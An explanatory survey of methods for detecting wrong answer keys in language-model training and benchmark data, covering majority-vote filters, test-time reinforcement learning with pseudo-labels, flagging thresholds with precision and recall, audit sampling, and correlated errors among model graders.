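*Magistral* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the company Mistral, describes a filter that removes problems whose majority answer contradicts the key. The team first trained a 24-billion-parameter model on an initial selection of problems, because a weaker model would have failed many that were merely hard. This model then answered every problem in the original collection sixteen times. The team dropped the easiest problems, those the model never solved, and those where a majority of the responses agreed on an answer other than the key. Together, the filters reduced 699,000 problems to 38,000, but the published counts don't show how many keys the majority contradicted.

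*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter condition, keeping a problem only if the majority answer matched the key. DeepSeek-R1 attempted each problem up to eight times. Many of the problems came from online sources, and text recognition had introduced errors into some questions and answers. People who inspected the problems that the model consistently failed often found an ambiguous question or a text-recognition error. About 49,000 problems remained after this and several other filters.

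A more lenient rule is to accept a key if any solution reaches it. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied this rule in *Aryabhata 2* to 1.36 million exam questions from the Indian education company PhysicsWallah, after noticing that some keys were wrong. A large open model solved each question once, and a model judge compared its answer with the key. Questions that failed got four more solutions, and those that failed again got sixteen more. The three stages accepted about 80, 8 and 4 percent of the questions.

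*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares two models instead of counting votes for an answer. A weak model and a strong model each made sixteen attempts at every task, and the researchers removed a task if the weak model matched the answer key more often than the strong one did. They found that this pattern often came from a wrong key, and they suspect that the weak model had memorized the question and its wrong answer during earlier training. They also removed tasks on which the strong model never matched the key.

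Suppose a strong model and a weak model each make sixteen attempts at each of seven invented tasks. The table applies every rule to the same responses to show where the rules differ, although the real projects used different models and numbers of attempts. It leaves out the filters for easy tasks.

| Task | Key | Strong model: matches key | Strong model: top other answer | Weak model: matches key | Drop if majority contradicts key | Keep if majority matches key | Keep if any response matches | Drop if weak model beats strong |
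|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problem | right | 11 | 2 | 4 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Copying error in the key | wrong | 1 | 15 | 0 | drop | drop | keep | keep |
| Wrong key that the weak model memorized | wrong | 2 | 13 | 10 | drop | drop | keep | drop |
| Key that contains a common mistake | wrong | 10 | 6 | 6 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Hard problem, scattered answers | right | 2 | 3 | 0 | keep | drop | keep | keep |
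| Hard problem, tempting wrong answer | right | 3 | 12 | 1 | drop | drop | keep | keep |
| Problem beyond both models | right | 0 | 4 | 0 | drop | drop | drop | drop |

The strong model's votes are almost the same on the task with the memorized key and the task with the tempting wrong answer, with at least three quarters of its responses agreeing on an answer other than the key. The key is wrong in the first task and right in the second, so a rule that uses only these votes cannot separate them. The weak model's votes do separate them here, but only because it had memorized the wrong key.

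The hard problem with scattered answers shows how *Magistral*'s rule differs from the one in *AceReason-Nemotron*. The most common answer has three of the sixteen votes, and the key has two. Three votes are no reason to doubt the key, so it makes sense to require that more than half of the responses agree on a different answer before counting it as a contradiction.

Accepting a key if any of 21 attempts matches it helps keep hard tasks whose keys are correct. If a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, at least one attempt will match a correct key with probability 1 − 0.9²¹, or 89 percent. The rule also accepts many wrong keys. If 5 percent of the model's responses contain the same error as the key, the rule accepts the key with probability 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66 percent. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guesses would confirm the key 99.8 percent of the time, even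 if it was wrong. Each extra attempt also gives the judge another chance to accept an answer that doesn't match.

The rule removes a task whenever the weak model solves it more often than the strong model, even if the difference is due to chance. If both models solve a sound task half the time and each makes sixteen attempts, the rule will remove the task 43 percent of the time. Requiring the weak model to lead by several correct responses would prevent most of these mistaken removals.

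None of the four rules catches the key that contains a common mistake, because the strong model makes that mistake too.

These projects started with far more problems than they needed, so they could lose many sound ones and still have enough. Someone looking for flawed tasks wants the cases where the answer key contradicts the models' majority answer. *Magistral*'s comparison finds these most directly, provided that the tasks go to a reviewer with their vote counts instead of being deleted.

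### Training on the majority answer

*Magistral* also describes a cautious form of replacement for programming problems. The team ran the solutions it had collected for each contest problem on all of its tests and discarded any test on which the solutions disagreed too much. If the solutions agreed but none of them produced the expected output, the team replaced the expected output with the most common one. The sources listed these solutions as correct, so their agreement probably means more than agreement among arbitrary attempts by a model.

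Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model without an answer key. The model samples a group of responses to a question, and the majority answer becomes a pseudo-label. Responses that give this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training then proceeds as usual, and the updated model's responses determine the majority answer the next time the question comes up. The method is called "test-time" because it can train a model on the same questions the model has to answer in a test.

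*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Of eight responses, three give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and the other three each give a different answer. The wrong answer therefore becomes the pseudo-label. Under GRPO, the three responses that give it each get an advantage of 1.29, and the two correct responses each get −0.77. Training then makes the same wrong answer more likely to win the next vote, an effect known as confirmation bias.

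### Why more samples fix only some mistakes

Sampling more responses might seem to solve this problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show when it does and when it makes matters worse. (The two papers come from different groups.) Their analysis assumes that a question has two possible answers and that responses are independent samples from one fixed model. For a single question:

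- *p* is the probability that a response is correct.
- *m* is the number of responses, which is odd so that there are no ties.
- The population majority is the answer that would win if the model gave unlimited responses. It is correct if *p* is above 1/2 and wrong if *p* is below 1/2.
- *B* is 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is correct.
- *V* is the probability that the majority of the *m* responses differs from the population majority.
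- *U* is the probability that the majority of the *m* responses is wrong.

These quantities satisfy

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

When the population majority is correct, *B* is 0 and *U* equals *V*, so the pseudo-label is wrong only if the sampled majority differs from the population majority by chance. When the population majority is wrong, *U* equals 1 − *V*, and the pseudo-label is right only if that same chance difference occurs.

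Sampling variation shrinks quickly as *m* grows. If γ (gamma) is the distance between *p* and 1/2, then

V ≤ exp(−2mγ²)

The sampled majority can differ from the population majority only if the share of correct responses in the sample falls on the other side of 1/2 from its expected value, a deviation of at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the probability of a deviation that large.

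The exact probabilities come from the binomial distribution. The majority is correct if at least 9 of 17 responses are correct, or at least 33 of 65.

| *p* | *m* | *B* | *V* (exact) | Upper limit on *V* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 0 | 19.9% | 71.2% | 19.9% |
| 0.6 | 65 | 0 | 5.1% | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.4 | 17 | 1 | 19.9% | 71.2% | 80.1% |
| 0.4 | 65 | 1 | 5.1% | 27.3% | 94.9% |

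Sampling 65 responses instead of 17 cuts the error from 20 to 5 percent when *p* is 0.6, but raises it from 80 to 95 percent when *p* is 0.4. The formula's upper limit is far above the exact binomial probability in every row, so the exact probability is a better basis for choosing how many responses to sample.

As the number of responses per question grows, the share of wrong pseudo-labels in a dataset approaches the share of questions whose population majority is wrong. Suppose *p* is 0.6 for 80 questions and 0.4 for another 20. On average, 17 responses per question produce about 32 wrong pseudo-labels, and 65 responses produce about 23. More responses bring the average closer to 20 but never below it.

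The votes do not show which questions these are. With 65 responses, a typical result is 39 votes to 26, whether *p* is 0.6 or 0.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can identify a wrong population majority without outside information, such as a trusted key.

Most math questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can win the vote even when *p* is well below 1/2. For example, it will usually win if 30 percent of responses are correct and the rest are spread over a dozen wrong answers. It only has to be more common than the most popular wrong answer.

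### Runs that succeed and runs that collapse

Wang and colleagues ran TTRL with five small models on six benchmarks, training on the benchmark questions themselves. Accuracy was higher after training than before in 23 of the 30 combinations and lower in four. In the other three, training collapsed. Five of these seven failures were on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, which made up only ten of the 30 combinations. This may be because wrong answers match more easily when there are few options, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

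One of the collapses shows confirmation bias. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult high-school competition, and its pseudo-labels were almost all wrong from the start. During training, the average share of responses that gave the majority answer rose towards 100 percent while accuracy fell to zero. Someone who watched only agreement would have thought the model was improving.

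*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in longer runs. Majority answers worked as rewards only for models that had extra training in mathematics. For the other models, rewards rose, but accuracy on separate test questions then dropped. A general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters improved on science questions at first, but after 500 steps it collapsed to a single output that maximized agreement.

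The model's earlier training made a large difference. A Llama model that had failed under majority rewards improved after the researchers fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Fine-tuning it on the final solutions alone did not help.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable results in *TTPO*. They trained three models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on a dataset that has answer keys, and compared training with and without the keys. The table gives average accuracy on five math competitions. In self-distillation, the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has been given the answer.

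| Model size | Before training | GRPO with keys | Self-distillation with keys | TTPO, majority answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 34.6 | 35.7 | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.0 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| 8 billion | 58.6 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 62.6 |

Majority answers did at least as well as answer keys here, but the methods compared differ in more than their labels. TTPO combines self-distillation with penalties for responses that disagree with the majority, so some of its lead may come from the better algorithm. The researchers also report the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) from each run, which can hide a later collapse. Wang and colleagues report the last checkpoint because nobody knows in advance when a run will start to deteriorate.

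Wang, Lu and colleagues also suggest how a model can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. When they trained the smallest model on AIME 2026, the majority answer was wrong for about 85 percent of the problems. Even then, about 79 percent of the responses that disagreed with it were wrong too. For example, if 20 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 9 give the right one and 35 give different wrong answers, then penalizing the 44 responses outside the majority is correct for 35 of them.

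TTPO uses this asymmetry by penalizing disagreement and treating agreement separately. The asymmetry is much less helpful for checking a key, because correcting a key requires knowing the right answer, while penalizing an answer only requires knowing that it is wrong.

### Overwriting only the suspect keys

A compromise is to keep the answer keys and replace one only when the majority answer looks trustworthy. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach during training. It begins by distinguishing wrong keys that the model can produce as answers from those it cannot.

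The researchers call a wrong key inactive if no response matches it. Every reward is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. A wrong key is active if some responses match it, and training then rewards those responses and pushes the model towards the error. The key of 74 in the pencil task is active if even one response makes the same mistake, while a garbled key such as "7#4" would be inactive. Whether a key is active depends on the model and can change during training.

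The method, called online label refinement, leaves all the keys alone for the first few passes through the data (five in the best-performing setting). After that, it overwrites a key with the current majority answer when two conditions hold:

- The share of responses that give the majority answer has been rising. The method fits a straight line to this share over all the passes so far and requires its slope to exceed a threshold, for which 0.05 per pass worked best on math.
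- The current majority answer is also the one that has won most often in earlier passes.

Suppose 84 is the majority answer to the pencil task in each of the first five passes, with 5, 6, 8, 10 and 11 of 16 responses. The line fitted to its share of responses rises by 0.1 per pass, so both conditions hold and 84 replaces 74 in the answer key. This corrects the key's error because the model has learned enough arithmetic from other tasks to give 84 more often than any other answer.

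Yang and colleagues tested the method on 800 math problems, after deliberately corrupting between 10 and 90 percent of the keys. They used a base model with 4 billion parameters, which averaged 24.8 percent on six math benchmarks before training. With half of the keys corrupted, the results were:

| Training method | Active wrong keys | Inactive wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the corrupted keys | 35.5 | 36.1 |
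| GRPO with label refinement | 41.9 | 44.9 |

TTRL, which did not use the answer keys, reached 36.9. Discarding every key was only slightly better than training on a set in which half were wrong, and correcting some of them was better than either. However, TTRL did better than label refinement with active wrong keys on three benchmarks outside the training domain, averaging 57.7 percent to its 53.9 percent.

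In the run with active wrong keys, more than 90 percent of the majority answers that met both conditions were correct. Dropping either condition lowered that accuracy by about 20 percentage points. With 90 percent active wrong keys, label refinement raised the average from 21.7 to only 25.1 percent, about the model's score before training.

The corrupted keys may have been easier to correct than keys with real mistakes. The researchers chose which keys to corrupt regardless of whether the model could solve the problem, so the model could often find the right answer. Real mistakes may cluster on hard or badly worded problems. The theory behind the method also assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key.

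The method's conditions also make it miss two kinds of error. If the model has learned to give the key's wrong answer, that answer is the majority, so the method leaves it in place. If the model answers 84 in all sixteen responses from the first pass, the method never replaces the key's 74, because the share of responses answering 84 cannot rise. Catching the clearest contradictions therefore requires a separate comparison with the key before training starts.

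### When a majority is weak evidence

On hard tasks, when the model's majority answer contradicts the key, the model is usually wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 keys are wrong. If the majority answer is right on 99 percent of tasks, it will contradict about 20 wrong keys and 10 right ones, so two thirds of the contradictions point to a wrong key. If it is right on 95 percent, it will contradict 19 wrong keys and 49 right ones, and the proportion falls to 28 percent. If it is right on 70 percent, the proportion is below 5 percent. (These figures ignore the few tasks on which both the key and the majority answer are wrong.) A contradiction is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong key on olympiad problems than on grade-school arithmetic.

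In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) tested eleven open models with up to 8 billion parameters on problems from two datasets that researchers often use for training. On 41 problems, none of the models matched the answer key in 1,024 attempts each, so any majority answer they produced contradicted the key. The keys are probably right, because at least one of two stronger models reproduced each key within two attempts. The problems would not necessarily have looked hard to a reviewer, since none scored above 6.5 out of 10 on an estimate of their difficulty for people.

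When a model's majority answer differs from the key, a much stronger model can help show whether the key is wrong. If the stronger model agrees with the key, the weaker model's majority answer is a poor reason to change it. If both models give the same answer, the key is more likely to be wrong, though their agreement is not conclusive.

Tempting wrong answers are harder to deal with because they produce large majorities. In the marble task, a model that does not account for only seven marbles remaining will answer 3/32 repeatedly. A vote of 14 to 2 for 3/32 would look as convincing as the same vote for the correct answer, 3/28. Before changing a key, a reviewer should therefore ask what error would lead to the majority answer, as well as what error would lead to the key.

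Repeated samples from one model also add less evidence than the same number of independent judgments would, because they all come from the same set of preferences. The 65th response makes it clearer which answer the model prefers but gives no new reason to think that answer is right. Sixteen responses from each of three models are more informative than 48 from one, even though different models sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

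Votes should be counted separately for each model, because a model with many more responses can outweigh the others in a pooled count. Suppose the answer key is 74. One model answers 84 in 40 of its 48 responses and 74 in the other eight, while two other models each answer 74 in all eight of their responses. The pooled count favors 84 by 40 to 24, although two of the three models support the key. Reporting each model's majority answer, with the share of its responses that gave it, makes the disagreement visible.

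## Setting the threshold for flagging a task

A flag marks a task as suspected of being flawed. Disagreement rates and majorities against an answer key vary in size, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough for a flag. This is like choosing the cutoff for a rare-disease screening test, because most tasks are sound and even a small error rate among them can produce more false flags than correct ones.

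Precision and recall describe flags as well as graders, but here they count tasks instead of responses. The precision of a flagging rule is the share of flagged tasks that are flawed, and its recall is the share of flawed tasks that it flags. If π is the share of all tasks that are flawed, R is the recall and F is the share of sound tasks that get a false flag, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

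Suppose a dataset has 10,000 tasks, of which 400 (4 percent) are flawed and 9,600 are sound. The table compares a loose rule with a strict one.

| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks flagged | 280 (70%) | 200 (50%) |
| Sound tasks flagged | 288 (3%) | 48 (0.5%) |
| All flags | 568 | 248 |
| Precision | 49% | 81% |
| Flawed tasks left in place | 120 | 200 |

About half of the loose rule's flags are false, even though it flags only 3 percent of sound tasks. If only 1 percent of tasks were flawed, with R and F unchanged, precision would fall to 19 percent for the loose rule and 50 percent for the strict one.

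A precision measured on one dataset may therefore not hold on another. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used trained classifiers to flag suspicious labels in ten standard datasets and paid crowd workers to check them. On average, 51 percent of the checked labels were wrong, but the share ranged from 15 of 100 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 275 of 307 on AudioSet, a set of sound clips. Errors are very rare in MNIST, which only partly explains its low figure. The study found errors about four times as often in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, as in AudioSet, yet only 26 percent of the CIFAR-100 flags were right.

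### What each mistake costs

If the loose rule flags everything the strict rule flags, loosening the threshold adds 320 flags, 80 of them on flawed tasks. The added flags therefore have a precision of only 25 percent, which matters more for choosing the threshold than the loose rule's overall precision of 49 percent.

If people review every flag and always decide correctly, the dataset loses no sound tasks. At five minutes per review, checking the flags takes 21 hours under the strict rule and 47 under the loose rule. In the extra 26 hours, reviewers find one flawed task for every four reviews. The loose rule is therefore better if finding a flawed task is worth more than 20 minutes of review.

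If a team deletes flagged tasks without review, the loose rule removes 80 more flawed tasks but also 240 more sound ones. It is therefore better only if a flawed task does more than three times as much harm as a sound task does good.

In general, let *r* be the cost of a review, *s* the cost of losing a sound task and *f* the cost of keeping a flawed one. Loosening the threshold is worthwhile as long as the precision of the added flags is above

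- *r* / *f*, if people review every flag
- *s* / (*s* + *f*), if the team deletes flagged tasks without review

These losses are hard to quantify, but rough estimates are often enough to choose between two rules. A team with more problems than it needs can accept deleting some sound ones, but the loss is greater if the false flags fall mostly on hard problems, which are scarcer. The harm from a flawed task also varies. A wrong answer key does more damage when some responses match it than when none do, so the threshold for flagging it should be lower.

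### Any, majority or unanimous disagreement

With several graders, the threshold can be the number that must reject a task before it is flagged. Suppose three solvers, whose errors are independent, each answer all 10,000 tasks. Each solver contradicts the answer key on 70 percent of the flawed tasks and 5 percent of the sound ones.

| Flag the task if | Flawed tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged | Precision | Flawed tasks missed |
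|---|---|---|---|---|
| any solver contradicts the key | 389 | 1,369 | 22% | 11 |
| at least two do | 314 | 70 | 82% | 86 |
| all three do | 137 | 1 | 99% | 263 |

The any rule flags more sound tasks as the panel grows, and with ten such solvers it would flag 40 percent of them. The table makes the majority rule look better than it is. Real solvers share some mistakes, so two or three of them will contradict a correct key more often than the table shows.

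*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports real counts for a related problem. Five models read the instructions, reference solutions and grading scripts of 50 bioinformatics tasks, in which experts had separately corrected 24 flaws. Of those flaws, 20 were identified by at least one model, 15 by at least two and 11 by at least three. Requiring two models to agree therefore found more flaws than the best single model, which identified 13.

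The any rule produced 383 findings, including duplicates. That was manageable for 50 tasks, and the researchers sorted through the findings that did not match an expert correction in under an hour. At a similar rate, 10,000 tasks would produce more than 76,000 findings. The models were reading tasks rather than grading responses, so a cross-check would have different rates, but the same trade-off between catching more flaws and reviewing more findings applies.

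Truong and colleagues found the same ordering when they combined three statistical signals to look for the 88 invalid questions among 997 from GSM8K. Requiring all three signals gave the most precise flags but missed the most invalid questions. Flagging a question on any one signal found the most invalid questions, and a majority vote fell in between.

### Thresholds that researchers have used

The team behind the Skywork-OR1 dataset used repeated votes to remove badly written math problems. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters each rated every problem 16 times as acceptable or not. The team kept a problem if at least 9 of the 32 votes were favorable. (Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, who reused the data, give the cutoff as more than 9.)

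This flagging rule is strict because removing a problem takes at least 24 unfavorable votes. Neither model can cast more than 16, so each must reject the problem in at least half of its ratings. The rule removed only 1,000 to 2,000 problems from a collection that had started at about 105,000.

People had inspected a few hundred problems beforehand and found some incomplete questions, including "Which number is greater than 0.7". The votes were needed because these questions had passed an earlier filter, which kept only problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. However, the report gives no precision or recall for the cutoff. The votes also covered only clarity, completeness, formatting and irrelevant text, so a clear problem with a wrong answer key would pass.

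Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used the any rule in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected those that at least one model missed. They call the corrected sets platinum benchmarks. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer key for one. Of 270 high-school math questions, they removed only two.

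The any rule was practical for GSM8K because leading models already answered about 95 percent of its questions correctly. On olympiad problems, it could flag most of the dataset for review. It also missed some flaws, as Vendrow and colleagues expected, because it skipped questions when every model agreed with the key. Truong and colleagues later found 16 more invalid questions in GSM8K, although some of these may be grading faults, which the platinum revision did not count.

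Truong and colleagues looked for unusual patterns in the responses of 40 to 91 models, depending on the benchmark. A model that does well on a whole benchmark should be more likely than others to answer any one of its questions correctly, so a question that stronger models miss more often than weaker ones may be flawed. Reviewers read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and in the best case 42 of the 50 (84 percent) were flawed.

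That figure is the highest of nine, so a new user should not expect to match it. Reviewing a fixed number of questions also sets a different threshold on each benchmark. Fifty questions are 20 percent of the 252 on clinical knowledge but less than 1 percent of the 5,693 in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark.

### From confidence to response patterns

An earlier approach flagged a label when models confidently disagreed with it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four models, each with four prompts, judge whether the text in each of 640 examples was consistent with its source, then averaged the predictions. The models disagreed with 17.5 to 39.4 percent of the labels, depending on the dataset, and experts found that between 28 and 62 percent of these were wrong. Disputed labels were more likely to be wrong when the models were more confident, and more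 than two thirds were wrong when confidence exceeded 95 percent.

Newer work also considers which models disagree. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, they fitted a curve that relates a model's general ability to its probability of matching the key. They did this twice, once assuming that an arbitrarily strong model would always match the key (*d* = 1) and once assuming that it never would (*d* = 0). The score is

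Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ measures how well the curve fits the answers. A positive score means that the answers fit better with stronger models moving away from the key, and the question gets a flag.

The method flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Of these, 81 percent had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged questions. The method therefore found about 710 flawed questions and missed roughly 550, a recall of only about 56 percent.

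Precision was 92.7 percent in the more suspicious half of the flags, which implies about 69 percent in the other half. The lower figure is more useful than the overall precision for deciding whether to review the less suspicious half.

A simpler score did nearly as well. Ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models' answers differed from the answer key gave 91.5 percent precision in the top 200, compared with 95 percent for the fitted curves and 73.5 percent when all models counted equally. These three figures exclude questions with no single best answer. For a small project, counting only strong models' answers may be enough. The fitted curves also need many models. Their precision in the top 100 fell from 98 percent with the full panel to 90 percent with 29 models and 71 percent with seven.

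The study used GPT-5.4 rather than people to judge which keys were wrong, so the reported precision may be too high if GPT-5.4 makes the same mistakes as the panel. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel barely changed the ranking, but the other models could still share its errors.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found much lower precision on cybersecurity questions. They flagged a question if at least five of ten models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. An automated checker that searched for evidence examined 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions. It confirmed 238 wrong keys (23.8 percent), rejected 653 flags and left 107 undecided. Several of the models were small, and cybersecurity facts change over time, so half the panel could easily share an outdated or mistaken belief.

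### Different cutoffs for different answers and graders

When two solvers agree on an answer that differs from the key, their agreement is weaker evidence that the task is flawed if there are few possible answers. If both miss a question with four options and choose at random among the wrong ones, they will agree a third of the time. Two matching answers might therefore be enough to flag a calculation but not a multiple-choice question.

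Hard multiple-choice questions need extra care. Land and Bikel's method flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, even though two independent experts had answered each one correctly. On these questions, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong option.

When answers are in words, a model judge can reject correct ones. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on 60 answers with labels from two people who hadn't seen those verdicts. The judge's 16 acceptances were all correct, but 10 of its 44 rejections were wrong. All ten involved a paraphrase, another name for the same thing or an equivalent unit. For answers in words, a rejection from this judge should therefore count for less than an acceptance.

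The same score can also mean different things from different graders. Garg and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model to rate solutions from 0 to 10. It gave almost all of them a 10, and only about half of those were correct. After they trained it to judge solutions, its ratings followed the share of correct solutions much more closely. Before that training, a rule such as "flag if the judge's rating is at least 9" would have been almost useless.

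Setting a separate cutoff for each group of tasks requires evidence for each group, which limits how finely one can divide the tasks. A few groups, such as numbers, expressions, words and multiple choice, are usually more practical than dozens.

### Calibrating the threshold on an audit sample

An audit sample is a random set of tasks that people check carefully. It must include unflagged tasks, because checking only flagged ones measures only precision. Most of the studies above checked only the cases their method had flagged. Nahum and colleagues, for example, treated a label as correct whenever the models agreed with it, so their audit could not find errors that the models had missed.

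The first step is to write down what counts as a flaw, because the definition can change the results a great deal. In Truong and colleagues' comparison, 88 GSM8K questions, about 9 percent of the total, were invalid when only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys counted as flaws. When grading faults also counted, about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid.

The next step is to run every grader on every task, choose a few candidate thresholds and draw a random sample from each resulting group. For the loose and strict rules, the audit might look like this:

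| Group | Tasks | Audited | Found flawed | Estimated flawed tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both rules | 248 | 100 | 81 | 201 (178 to 219) |
| Flagged by the loose rule only | 320 | 100 | 25 | 80 (54 to 111) |
| Flagged by neither | 9,432 | 300 | 4 | 126 (34 to 319) |

The intervals come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which works even when a sample contains few flaws. The precision of each group is fairly clear, but the number of missed flaws is not. The loose rule's estimated recall is 281 / (281 + 126), or 69 percent, but uncertainty about the unflagged tasks alone means it could be from 47 to 89 percent. If the audit covered 1,200 unflagged tasks and found 15 flawed, the range would narrow to 59 to 81 percent.

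Auditing 500 tasks takes about 42 hours at five minutes each, almost as long as reviewing all 568 flags. With only 10,000 tasks, it makes more sense to review every flag and spend the rest of the time on unflagged tasks. The same audit would be a small part of the work if there were 250,000 tasks.

A few precautions keep the estimates honest:

- **Fix the sample before anyone reads it.** For *MisleadQA* (2026), the researchers selected 150 questions in advance and had two people check each one independently. Both approved 149 of them. Even so, if this had been a simple random sample, the true share of questions with a problem could have been as high as 3.7 percent.
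- **Hide the flags from the reviewers.** The auditor for *MIRROR* (2026) labeled questions without seeing the automated scores, which might have influenced the labels.
- **Have two qualified people check each task and discuss their disagreements.** Nahum and colleagues' two experts agreed on 75.7 percent of disputed examples at first and 93.2 percent after discussion. Crowd workers agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

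The team can then choose the threshold from the estimated precision, the missed flaws and the costs. A threshold may look best on the audit sample partly by chance, especially if the team tried many. It is safer to choose the threshold on one half of the sample and measure its performance on the other.

The team should keep the threshold fixed when applying it to the remaining tasks. If they adjust it after seeing which tasks it flags, the measured precision and recall no longer apply. A new judge, prompt or source of tasks can also change the error rates, so the team should run a new audit after any of these changes.

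## When graders share the same mistakes

Suppose two graders each give the wrong verdict on 10 percent of responses. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of responses (0.1 × 0.1). If they tend to be wrong on the same responses, that share is higher, and the correlation between their errors determines how much higher.

Count each grader's error as 1 when its verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the graders err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the correlation φ (phi) is

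φ = (P(both err) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The numerator is the excess of joint errors over what independence would give. The denominator puts that excess on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the graders always err together. Rearranging gives

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 in a panel of model judges. If two graders are each wrong on 10 percent of responses and their errors have that correlation, both are wrong on 4.5 percent of responses (0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09 = 0.045).

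Two graders that are both wrong about a response agree with each other, so cross-checking cannot see these errors.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so they agree | 1% | 4.5% |
| One wrong, so they disagree | 18% | 11% |
| Both right | 81% | 84.5% |

The correlated pair looks more reliable because its graders disagree less often, and the disagreement rate alone is not enough to detect the correlation. Two independent graders that each err about 6 percent of the time would also disagree on 11 percent of responses, but both would be wrong on only 0.3 percent. Measuring the correlation requires knowing the right verdicts. If people check 200 responses and find that each grader is wrong on 20 and both are wrong on 9, the correlation is (0.045 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.39.

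Shared mistakes also produce false flags. Suppose two solvers each contradict the answer key on 5 percent of 9,600 sound tasks. If their errors are independent, both contradict it on about 24 tasks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both contradict it on about 202, so flagging every task where both disagree with the key produces about eight times as many false flags as it would if the errors were independent.

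### Votes that are not independent

People have long hoped that several imperfect graders could add up to a good one. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. It states that if every voter is right more often than wrong and they vote independently, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right. If each voter is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time with three voters, 90 percent with nine and 98 percent with 25. The theorem does not guarantee this improvement when voters share mistakes.

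Software engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to make systems safer by having separate programmers write versions of a program and combining the outputs by vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea by running 27 versions on a million inputs. Programmers at two universities had written the versions from one specification without working together. Most versions rarely failed, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

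Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of model judges is worth. Nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the label indicates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it indicates which of two explanations is more plausible. Every item also has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treats the most common of these as correct.

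The effective number of graders is the number of independent graders that would carry as much information as the panel. For *k* graders whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI, the average correlation over all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Five judges would have been equivalent to 1.96. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited panel could not exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

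| Dataset | Effective number | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rates but errs independently of the others. The simulation lets those rates vary with the difficulty of the item, so the gap is not simply a matter of some items being hard for everyone. Across the three datasets, the panel did no better than its best member, beyond a difference of 0.2 points on MNLI that is within the noise. (Nobody can pick out the best member without labels, so this is not a recipe for replacing the panel.)

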